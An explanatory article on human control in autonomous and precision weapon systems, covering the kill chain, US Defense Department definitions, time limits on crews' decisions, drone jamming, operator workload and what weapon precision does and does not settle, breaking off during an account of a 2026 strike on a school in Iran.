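# Human-machine teaming and human augmentation in fast, precise weapon systems

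## What "human in the loop", teaming and augmentation mean

In weapon systems, human-machine teaming means that people and machines each do part of an attack and respond to each other. On a warship, for example, a radar detects an incoming missile, a computer works out where the gun should point, and a sailor decides whether to fire. Human augmentation means equipment, drugs or procedures that raise a person's perception, thinking or physical performance above its unaided level. Night-vision goggles are an old example, and brain implants are a very new one. Armed forces use both teaming and augmentation in weapons that can detect, aim and strike faster and more accurately than an unaided person. Most forces that field such weapons still say that a human must decide on the use of force.

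That claim is hard to check as it stands, because an attack involves many decisions. Military planners divide an attack into six steps, called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. When most people talk about a human pulling the trigger, they mean the engagement, which is the use of a weapon against a particular target, but many of the important decisions come earlier.

### One air strike, step by step

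Take an invented but ordinary case. An air force is hunting a truck-mounted rocket launcher somewhere in a wooded valley.

To find a target, a drone circles over a valley and films it. A person chose the valley, based on an intelligence report or a hunch. Until recently a person also had to watch the video, but image-recognition software can now scan it and flag anything shaped like a large truck.

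**Fix.** The air force must now identify the object and locate it precisely enough to aim at it. Software calculates its coordinates from the drone's position and camera angle, and a classifier gives it a label and a confidence score. An analyst checks the label, perhaps against a second sensor, because a logging truck under a tarpaulin can look like a rocket launcher.

**Track.** When the truck moves off, keeping a camera on it is mostly machine work. If it passes under trees and a truck comes out the other side, software can estimate the odds that it is the same truck, but a person usually has to decide.

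**Target.** The commander and staff decide whether to attack, with which weapon and when. They ask who lives nearby and consult a legal adviser. Software can match the launcher to an available aircraft, estimate the blast and rank the launcher against other targets.

**Engage.** A pilot releases a bomb, but the aircraft's computer may well have calculated the moment of release, and a guidance kit steers the bomb toward its target.

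**Assess.** Software compares images from before and after the strike. An analyst judges whether the launcher is out of action, and the commander decides whether to return to an earlier step and strike again.

So a machine can do some of the work at every step, and "the human" is usually several people. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people behind a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single first-person-view drone. A pilot flies this small aircraft by live video, another person watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive and a commander decides whether to strike.

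### Dividing the work and raising the worker

Almost everything in the valley strike is teaming. The pilot might also have worn night-vision goggles and taken a stimulant to stay alert on a long flight. Those are augmentation, because they make the pilot better at the work without taking any of it away. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person or the machine did a particular piece of work. An analyst who spots the launcher through a better thermal camera still found it, so the camera is augmentation, but it is teaming when software finds the launcher and the analyst checks the result.

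Helmet displays are used for both augmentation and teaming. A visor that shows the pilot an infrared picture of the ground at night extends the pilot's eyesight, which is augmentation. If software also draws a box around a vehicle in that picture and labels it hostile, the visor is showing an identification that the pilot did not make. The pilot sees the picture and the label together and may find it hard to separate them. When deciding whether to use force, the pilot can treat the picture as evidence, but the label is already a conclusion, which the pilot can accept or reject.

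### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's share of control refer to a loop. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot take a given step until that person acts. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts on its own while the person watches and can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time.

The phrase "a given step" causes trouble because a person might control at least four things in an attack. They might control the class of targets, such as anti-ship missiles or tanks, or the individual target, such as a particular launcher in a valley. They might also control release, when the weapon leaves the aircraft or somebody switches the gun on, and whether to abort after release, if that is possible.

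A person may control one of these without controlling the others. An officer who approves a target may have no say over the weapon that arrives an hour later. A pilot may release a bomb toward coordinates received over a data link, at a place the pilot has never seen. Both are in the loop for something, so the phrase "a human in the loop" means little unless the speaker specifies which of these things the human controls.

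### The US definitions

The US military's definitions classify weapons mainly by who selects the target and don't use the "loop" terms. They appear in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs how the Pentagon develops, tests and fields such weapons. It replaced a 2012 version.

An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

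An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can end an engagement, including after a malfunction, before damage becomes unacceptable. The supervision does not place it in a separate, less autonomous category.

A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The system may acquire, track and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and home in at the end, as long as the operator controls which targets are selected.

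The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these categories to the loop terms: semi-autonomous to "in the loop", supervised to "on the loop", and autonomous to "out of the loop" or "full autonomy". The match is useful but loose, since under the directive a supervised weapon is also autonomous. The primer also notes that the categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A crude device can be autonomous and a very sophisticated one semi-autonomous. The directive does not apply to mines, although they go off with no operator nearby.

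When the department revised the 2012 text, it dropped the word "human" in front of "operator", but the new text defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. The older wording still circulates. Countries have never agreed on an international definition, and *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reports that people on all sides of the international debate have widely used the American one from 2012.

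A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if someone intends it to engage only targets an operator has selected. Some weapons fit both descriptions because the first depends on capability and the second on purpose.

### Testing the definitions on real weapons

A guided bomb sent to coordinates is the easy case. People chose the launcher as the target, somebody entered its position and a pilot released the bomb. The guidance kit steers towards those coordinates and cannot recognise a launcher, so if the launcher has moved, the bomb hits the place where it stood. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives today's precision-guided weapons as its example of the semi-autonomous category. The human is in the loop for selecting the target and releasing the bomb, but ordinarily nobody can abort the attack after release.

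A radar-homing missile is harder to fit into the definitions. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, described one in a March 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot believes that an enemy radar is in a certain place and is a legitimate target, and fires. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises or controls the missile after launch, and if the radar it finds is on the roof of a school, it hits the school.

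The directive nonetheless classes such weapons as semi-autonomous, in a clause on "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch munitions. Crews must rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are those the operator selected. The operator is therefore predicting what the seeker will find. If the enemy crew shuts down its radar and another radar is transmitting nearby, the seeker may well home in on that one.

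If the pilot instead has no particular radar in mind and fires the same missile into an area where some radar will probably switch on, then on a plain reading the weapon has become autonomous, even though its hardware and code are the same. The missile selects the target, and the pilot has chosen only a class of targets. This is why the department ties its approvals to how it intends to use a weapon, and tells commanders not to use a weapon outside the terms of its approval.

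A ship's gun switched to automatic falls on the other side of the line. The Phalanx is a radar-directed Gatling gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. When too many are coming in for the crew to handle, Horowitz explained, an operator can turn on an algorithm that targets and hits them. By his count some 40 militaries have fielded autonomous systems, often of this automated kind, since the early 1980s. A person chose the class of target and the moment to switch over, while the machine picks each missile and fires. It is an autonomous weapon and, so long as a sailor can stop it in time, an operator-supervised one. (Defensive guns of this sort get lighter treatment in the approval rules.)

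Horowitz's newer example, which contrasts with the radar-homing missile, is a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives on its target). Developers can now train an image classifier on pictures of Russian tanks, load it into the munition and send it to look for one. The directive explicitly treats a particular model of tank as a type of target, not a "specific target group", so the munition is autonomous.

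| Weapon | Who picks the class of target | Who picks the individual target | Who releases it | Who can abort | US category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided bomb sent to coordinates | Person | Person | Person | Ordinarily nobody | Semi-autonomous |
| Radar-homing missile fired at a known radar | Person | Person, but the seeker has to find it again | Person | Nobody | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun on automatic | Person | Machine | Machine, after a person switches the mode | Person, given time | Operator-supervised autonomous |
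| Munition searching an area for any tank of one type | Person | Machine | Person | Nobody, in Horowitz's example | Autonomous |

The table's column for aborting does not match the categories. A person can still stop only one of the weapons after it has begun, and that weapon is one of the two autonomous ones.

### The dispute of 2026

These were questions for specialists until early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude AI models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons. Chief executive Dario Amodei's stated reason was that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The report adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using any of these systems in a fully autonomous weapon. Horowitz objected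 to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", "because nobody knows what they mean", though he did not object to the company's position. The directive has no such category, and the phrase could cover a Phalanx in automatic mode or only a weapon that nobody can stop.

On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early October 2026, so the debate is still about the 2023 definitions, which critics have challenged in two different ways.

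Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would keep the categories but define them more precisely, especially "specific target group". The directive gives examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but does not settle how narrowly a group must be defined. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them down one by one.

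The directive gives part of the answer, because it requires a weapon to break off or ask for more input if it cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended. But the answer then depends on what the commander intended. A drone cannot distinguish a tank in the original formation from any other tank of its type. The attack on a particular group has therefore become a search for a type of vehicle inside a boundary, which is very close to what the munition in the last row of the table does. The answer also matters in practice, because a semi-autonomous swarm can skip the senior review that an autonomous one would generally need.

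In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande argue for a broader definition. They say people still take "weapon system" to mean the thing that flies, although the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs the drones can also select and engage targets in the directive's sense. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or commands one. This follows from the directive's own logic. But they also include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", a far larger set that would seem to include planning tools even when a person reviews every suggestion. Their paper also shows how inconsistently the vocabulary is used. They write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous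 systems in Ukraine.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says the department relied heavily on AI decision-support software to plan strikes in the war in Iran, and interprets the proposals in Congress as a demand to govern that software as well. Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous when software finds, identifies and ranks the targets, as long as an operator makes the selection. The definition sets no minimum for how long the operator must look or how much they must know, so a single click can satisfy it.

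In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, so that the operator does not become a rubber stamp. Five seconds is not long to study a target, yet the proposal would let operational commanders waive even this minimum and would exempt time-critical defensive systems entirely.

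## Why a person cannot always approve each shot

A crew under missile attack may have less than five seconds to spare for a human decision. A drone pilot can lose the radio link to the drone, and an officer in charge of several aircraft can attend to only one at a time. Armed forces have responded to each of these problems by having people decide earlier and in more general terms.

### How many seconds a crew has

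Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth is round, so a missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the horizon until it is quite close. The distance at which a ship's radar can first see it is roughly

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the radar in metres and h₂ is the height of the missile in metres. Geometry alone would give a factor of 3.57, but the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards and lets the radar see a little further. The larger factor allows for that.

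For a radar 20 m up a mast and a missile 5 m above the waves, the formula gives about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 680 m/s, twice the speed of sound, it takes about 41 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding, because the radar has to detect the missile and track it long enough to work out its course, and the interceptor needs time to reach it. The Rapier, a British land-based air defence missile, took six seconds from detection to launch, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Suppose a ship needs the same six seconds, its interceptor averages 900 m/s, and the captain wants to hit the incoming missile at least 5 km away. Against the faster missile, the ship has to launch its interceptor while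 the missile is still almost 9 km away, which leaves about 22 seconds for a human decision. If the captain also wants three seconds to see whether the first shot missed and enough time for a second shot, about 7 seconds remain. Against the slower missile, the crew would have more than 50 seconds in both cases, enough for a trained officer to look at the track, compare it with known flights and decide.

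These figures are for a single missile. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan said the US Navy began work on Aegis, the radar and computer system that directs air defence on many of its warships, because it expected large numbers of anti-ship missiles to arrive at almost the same time. If six of the faster missiles come over the horizon together, 22 seconds leaves less than four seconds for each.

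People's reactions are only part of the problem, because the formula also shows that a higher radar can detect a missile sooner. A radar on an aircraft at 8,000 m could detect the same missile from about 378 km, which is more than nine minutes away even at twice the speed of sound. A navy can therefore give people more time to decide by putting a sensor higher up and passing its data to the ship. But the aircraft may be elsewhere or out of action, so the ship needs a defence that works without it.

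On land the times are far shorter. A rocket fired at an armoured vehicle from 150 m away, flying at 300 m/s, arrives in half a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and nobody could identify the rocket and check who is standing nearby in the remaining time. Some armies fit vehicles with active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket or missile and fire a projectile or a blast of pellets at it. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 m away. On that estimate, such a system would be too slow for the rocket at 150 m even with no person involved. A reaction time of half a millisecond would reduce the minimum distance to about 10 m.

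### What the crew still controls

The Phalanx, an automatic ship's gun, can fire with or without a person's approval. In manual mode, its computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer does everything from searching for targets to checking whether they have been destroyed, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). At its full rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds, which leaves little time to reconsider.

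SIPRI lists three checks that the Phalanx's computer runs before firing in automatic mode: whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its present path, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum. The crew can adjust the speed limits. None of the checks identifies the object, and guns of this kind seldom carry the equipment that sends a coded query to an aircraft and waits for a friendly reply. Crews of air defence systems generally reduce the risk to civilian and friendly aircraft by loading their flight paths and marking out zones where it is safe to fire beforehand.

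It is unclear how often crews leave such guns on automatic. SIPRI assumed this was standard because the guns are a last line of defence, but Horowitz (2016) described an operator identifying threats in normal use. Navies publish little about their rules of engagement.

Aegis has more settings. Singer (2009), in *In the Loop?*, listed four:

- In Semi-Automatic, people work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what.
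- In Automatic Special, people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to carry them out.
- In Automatic, the crew sees the data but the system operates without them.
- In Casualty, the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit.

Crews can override any of these and can also shape the automatic reactions in advance. A US Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes how people insert "doctrine" into the system to adjust and select its responses to threats. Doctrine here means a set of rules. For example, the crew might let the ship fire at anything that is fast, low and closing from the north, and at nothing else. An officer writing such a rule has hours to think about it and can ask a lawyer. When a track later meets the conditions, the computer applies the officer's earlier judgment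 about that kind of track, which may not suit this particular one.

According to SIPRI, crews use the fully automatic mode of Aegis only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. In other situations, people usually do more. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their weapons, says that Aegis takes seconds to go from detection to engagement but that operators select the weapon.

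The Patriot, which defends areas on land against aircraft and missiles, has a similar choice of modes, and its crew chooses based on how imminent the threat is. Work (2021) notes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that Aegis and Patriot crews can also quickly return to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace. Robert Work, who was US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, defends the department's approach.

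Vehicle protection systems give the crew the least choice. All 17 models that SIPRI examined run the whole sequence without a person, because a person could not act in time. The crew can switch the system on, override it or shut it down. Published details of Israel's Trophy suggest that on an uncrewed vehicle it turns itself off if the remote operator loses contact. In practice, the commander decides whether to keep the system on when friendly infantry or civilians are close by, because many of these systems stop rockets with explosives that could also hurt those people.

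So the crew chooses when to activate a weapon, where it may fire and what sort of object counts as a target, and in most cases keeps a veto. But time limits a veto just as it limits an approval. A sailor with 7 seconds to approve a shot also has at most 7 seconds to notice that the computer is about to make a mistake, understand why and stop it. A tank crew has even less time, and can at most veto the next shot.

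A crew with more time may still not use the veto well, as happened when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. A specialist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years warned in a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the role automation leaves to people is hard to prepare for and perform.

There is often too little time for a person to approve each shot against incoming missiles and rockets, but this is not true of every automatic gun. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry turret, can reportedly detect a person 3 km away in daylight. Someone walking towards it from that distance would take more than half an hour to arrive, which leaves time for a human decision. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed the turret to carry out every step without an operator, but prospective buyers worried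 about mistakes and asked for safeguards. According to the company, all its users at the time of SIPRI's survey required an operator to enter a password and give the command to shoot.

### When the radio link fails

A pilot flying a first-person-view drone depends on two radio signals, the video from the drone and the steering commands sent to it. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies so that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal.

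The command link between pilot and drone tends to fail in the last stretch of the flight, just as the pilot is aiming. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the drone is 10 km from its pilot and 500 m from a jammer of equal power beside the target, the jamming at the drone is 20² = 400 times as strong as the pilot's signal. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

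Singer pointed out in 2009, well before the problem became routine, that an enemy could stop an armed robot from firing by cutting its connection if the robot needed a remote operator's authorisation to fire. Officers told him they disliked taking people out of the loop but wanted a backup for a robot that was "fighting blind".

Engineers in Ukraine have tried both to keep the connection and to do without it. They keep it by unrolling a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. That figure covers only one force, but it shows that jamming does not necessarily take the human out of the loop. The pilot of a cabled drone can watch the target and turn away until the last moment. However, cables have a finite length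 and, as Horowitz pointed out to Schneider, somebody can cut them.

The alternative is to let the drone finish the attack alone. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. If the link to the pilot drops, the drone continues the attack. A more capable version also stores images of tanks, trucks and other equipment. If the camera loses the vehicle, the software looks for the closest match to those images and steers towards it.

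The second version can do much more than complete an attack after jamming. Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones toward "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes told the BBC (cited in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). A cable can't be used at that range and a radio link is hard to maintain, so the software has to take over long before the last kilometre and find the target itself, rather than track one already found.

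Autonomous drones seem to be fairly common, but it is much less clear how reliable they are. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. An expert in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, sees AI target recognition practically every time Ukrainian units show long-range strikes on Russian logistics. But drone units choose which strikes to show, and they have little reason to include the ones that went wrong. There is little public evidence on how often the software hits the wrong target.

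The people closest to the technology are cautious about it. In the same UNN article, an expert warns that a drone's error on a 200 km flight might endanger friendly forces or civilians, and expects operators to stay involved for at least the medium term. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the drone and missile maker Fire Point, says her company uses image matching to correct the final approach, but that a human should make the final decision.

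Under the Pentagon's rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which Work quotes, an attack may continue after the link to the operator fails, as long as the operator had already selected the target. Whether a given drone meets that condition depends on what happened before and after the signal dropped.

A spokesman could say a human was in the loop in each of three strikes where the link to the drone failed, although the pilot approved something different in each. If the pilot marked a particular truck, the link failed 800 m away, and the drone followed the same truck to the end, the pilot approved that attack about as fully as somebody who fires a guided missile. If the truck drove behind a barn, the software lost it, and the drone hit a truck that came out the other side, the pilot still selected a truck, but the approval is only as good as the software's guess that it was the same one. If the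 link failed before the pilot had marked anything, and the drone then found a truck using its library of target types, the pilot had approved only a type of target and an area.

Even in the first case, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. In that time the truck may pull up beside a bus, or its crew may get out with their hands up. The pilot of a drone controlled by cable would see this and could steer away.

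Some officials want to go further than jamming requires. British defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Semafor. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, but a weaker reason to let the drone choose the target, at least where a cable would reach or a person can mark the target before the signal fades.

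### How many aircraft one person can manage

With no time pressure and a perfect radio link, a person can still run out of attention. Researchers who study how people control robots estimate the limit with a figure called fan-out:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly by itself for 60 seconds before it needs new instructions, which take 10 seconds to give. While the first drone flies alone, the operator can instruct six others before having to return to it. One operator can therefore handle 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7 drones.

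That is a fairly optimistic upper limit. The formula assumes that every drone needs the same attention at regular intervals, that no two need it at once, and that the operator works without pauses or mistakes. It also assumes that the operator understands the situation instantly when switching drones. If understanding it takes 5 seconds, each interaction lasts 15 seconds and the fan-out falls to 5.

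The assumption that requests arrive at regular intervals is least accurate in combat. Drones searching the same road are likely to find the same convoy at about the same moment. If four of them send requests for permission to attack at once, and the operator needs 30 seconds to consider each request, the last one waits 90 seconds before the operator looks at it. By then the convoy may have moved on, so the operator will feel pressure to spend less than 30 seconds on each.

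Singer reported that performance fell by an average of 50% when operators controlled two drones instead of one, and quoted a NATO study that called the goal of one operator for several vehicles "at best, very ambitious". If the drop applied to each drone, an operator would achieve about as much with two drones as with one. Those figures come from 2009, and drones have since become much better at flying themselves. Operators who no longer have to steer have more attention to spare, but somebody still has to look at what the drone has found.

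The formula has only two quantities, so there are only two ways to raise the result. Engineers can build vehicles that operate alone for longer, so more happens while nobody is watching. Or they can shorten each interaction, which better displays help with and some researchers hope brain-computer interfaces will too. But when the interaction is a decision about whether to kill someone, shortening it will at some point mean thinking less about the decision.

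The US Air Force faces this problem with its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that are meant to fly with a piloted fighter and carry sensors or missiles for it. By the same formula, the operator in the example can manage (60 + 10) ÷ 10 = 7 vehicles with their full attention. A fighter pilot is much busier. If flying the fighter and staying alive take up two-thirds of the pilot's attention, the pilot can manage only 7 ÷ 3, or about two aircraft. If approving a shot also takes 30 seconds rather than 10, the number drops to (60 + 30) ÷ 30 ÷ 3, or one. These inputs are invented, but they show why a pilot would want to say "patrol here and attack any fighter that comes through" instead of answering questions about each radar contact.

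Tests of uncrewed aircraft have so far shown more about the aircraft than about the pilot's workload. The US Air Force's first two prototypes, the General Atomics YFQ-42A and the Anduril YFQ-44A, began flying in August and October 2025. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, working with a crewed fighter and a radar aircraft, destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. In February 2026 the US Air Force reported flying its prototypes with separate mission software on board. A successful shot in a planned trial shows that the aircraft, missile and data links work together, but not how many such aircraft a pilot can supervise under fire.

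### Deciding before launch

When people can't approve each shot, they approve a larger action. One example is the CBU-105, a bomb that the United States used in Iraq in 2003. It glides over a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds a vehicle with laser and infrared sensors and attacks it. Only seconds pass between release and attack, so, as Work points out, keeping a person in the loop for every munition would require 40 operators for one bomb. The commander instead approves an attack on the group. Under the Pentagon's definitions, that makes the bomb semi-autonomous, even though no person picks the individual vehicles.

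Work argues more generally that a commander exercises appropriate human judgment when a weapon's attack follows directly from that commander's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. He considers supervision after that point optional, depending on the circumstances. This is consistent with current US policy, which, as Horowitz has also stressed, does not require a human in the loop. Work adds that requiring real-time supervision in all cases could backfire, because commanders might turn to less precise unguided weapons. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell after firing it either, but few people say they have lost control of it.

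The comparison with the shell works only up to a point. A gunner knows roughly where the shell will land and can find out what is there before firing. When a weapon searches for its own target, the place it hits depends on what its sensors detect on the way. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns on these weapons, describes a period after deployment in which a weapon can apply force to a target without direct human approval. The longer that period lasts and the more ground the weapon covers, the less the person who launched it can know about what it will find.

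The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew to its target's estimated position and then searched the area the target could have reached since launch. If a ship makes 30 knots and the missile takes half an hour to arrive, the ship could be anywhere within 28 km of where it started, an area of about 2,400 square kilometres. Doubling the flight time quadruples the area. That might be acceptable on an empty ocean, but on a busy shipping route the search area would include many ships other than the target.

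In the 1990s the Pentagon began to develop the LOCAAS, a small loitering munition that would search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers and destroy anything that matched its target library. The tests succeeded, but Work says that the department's leaders declined to field it because they judged the risk of hitting the wrong thing too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let an operator send the munition instructions, but it would have added to the cost and an enemy could have jammed it.

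General approval can be safe in the right surroundings. CAPTOR, a US Navy mine from 1979, sat on the deep ocean floor and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Nobody approved the individual attack, which could come months after the crew laid the mine. But the mine did not attack surface ships, friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were, and there was no civilian traffic at that depth, so the people who laid it could predict with some confidence what it would hit.

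Newer weapons are moving away from those conditions. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes weapons that cover larger areas, operate for longer and use more complex or changeable descriptions of what counts as a target. Each of these changes makes the result harder to predict. Stop Killer Robots is an international campaign for a treaty, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the Pentagon's leaders had much the same worry about LOCAAS.

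A person who decides before launch does so without information that arrives later. They may know that tanks are using a road, but not that refugees will join it an hour later. They also make one judgment about many attacks, so every drone that carries the same rules or image library can repeat a mistake in them.

It also becomes harder to say who was responsible. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that when an operator cannot really check a decision, more of the responsibility lies with the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what the system may do. That seems right, but it is much harder to apply than to state. Investigators can ask what was on the screen when a sailor fired at the wrong aircraft, but if a drone hits the wrong truck an hour into its flight, they have to ask who drew the search area, who chose the training pictures and who judged the two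 safe to use together. They may find that each of those people did their own job properly.

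## What precision does and does not settle

When a drone hits the wrong truck, the weapon itself may have worked perfectly. People would still call it a precise weapon, because "precision" can mean any of four things:

- The weapon lands close to its aim point.
- The aim point has the right coordinates, so the intended object is really there.
- The object is what the attackers think it is.
- Attacking the object is lawful and wise.

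Better guidance only makes a weapon land closer to its aim point. A spokesman who calls a strike precise may mean only that the weapon landed close to that point, while listeners assume more.

### Landing near the aim point

Engineers measure a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable, or CEP, which is the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the shots fall. If the misses scatter equally in all directions and follow a bell curve, the chance that a shot lands within a distance r of the aim point is

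P = 1 − (½)^((r/CEP)²)

If misses follow a bell curve, about one shot in 16 lands more than twice the CEP from the aim point. A real weapon may miss by far more than the curve predicts if its guidance kit breaks or loses its satellite signal.

Suppose a bomb has to land within 10 m of the middle of a building to destroy it. With a CEP of 100 m, each bomb has a 0.7% chance of doing so, and an air force would have to drop about 330 for a 90% chance of success. With a CEP of 5 m, a single bomb has a 94% chance. These figures are invented, but they show why accuracy matters so much to people nearby, since nearly all of the 330 bombs would land on something else.

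The best argument for precise weapons is that, as Horowitz told Schneider, guided weapons generally make civilian casualties less likely than the area bombing of the Second World War did. Horowitz said a strike on one compound in that war would have taken a couple of dozen aircraft and tens of thousands of pounds of bombs. Schneider guessed that using those methods against a Hezbollah compound recently in the news would have killed tens of thousands of people instead of 50 or 100. Schneider offered these figures in conversation, without a calculation, but it would be hard to argue that the difference is small.

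However, the comparison holds the number of targets fixed. A force that needs one bomb per building instead of 330 can attack many more buildings, including buildings in towns that it would once have left alone. Each strike may do much less harm, but if commanders order enough strikes, the campaign may do about as much harm as before, or more.

### Aiming at the right place

CEP measures how far weapons land from the aim point, not from the target. In the valley strike described earlier, software calculated the launcher's position from the drone's position and camera angle. If the drone is 3 km from the launcher and the camera angle is off by half a degree, the coordinates are wrong by about 26 m.

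When guidance errors and location errors are independent and both follow a bell curve, they combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

total error = √(guidance error² + location error²)

With a CEP of 5 m and a typical location error of 26 m, the total error is 26.5 m. Halving the CEP to 2.5 m reduces the total only to 26.1 m. If the coordinates are wrong, the more precise bomb is also more likely to hit whatever stands there, such as a neighbouring house.

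A weapon with a seeker can correct for bad coordinates at the end of its flight, but the seeker then has to distinguish a rocket launcher from a logging truck.

### Recognising the target

Suppose image-recognition software scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are rocket launchers, and correctly classifies 95% of the launchers and 95% of the other vehicles. It flags 19 of the 20 launchers, but it also flags 49 of the other 980 vehicles. Only 19 of its 68 alerts, or 28%, are correct. An air force that attacked every flagged vehicle with perfectly accurate bombs would destroy 49 vehicles that were not launchers.

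The share of correct alerts depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common launchers are among the vehicles. If a developer tests the same software on photographs, half of which show launchers, 95% of its alerts will be correct. To match that among the 1,000 vehicles, the software could wrongly flag only one of the 980 ordinary vehicles, so it would have to be right about them 99.9% of the time. A wider search tends to lower the share. If it covers twice as many ordinary vehicles but no more launchers, the share drops to 16%.

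A second check can remove most of the false alerts. If an analyst examines the 68 alerts with a different sensor and is also right 95% of the time, about 18 launchers and two or three other vehicles remain, so 88% of the remaining alerts are correct. This figure assumes that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the software's. If both use the same blurred picture, a tarpaulin that misleads the software may well mislead the analyst too, and the second check then removes few false alerts.

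Even a correct identification does not settle whether to attack. The launcher may be parked outside a hospital, and the law of war limits both what attackers may hit and how much civilian harm they may cause. Using a small, accurate bomb instead of a large, inaccurate one can make an attack lawful, but somebody still has to know that the hospital is there. A lawful attack can also be foolish, for example if it destroys a bridge that the attackers' own army needs a week later.

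### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in the south. It was a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week. Staff had called parents to collect their children, but many did not arrive in time, according to a statement from Iranian teachers' unions cited by Human Rights Watch (2026).

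The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images examined by Human Rights Watch show that a wall was built between the school and the rest of the compound in 2016. The school also gained its own street entrance, without a guard post, and by August 2017 a football pitch had been marked out in front.

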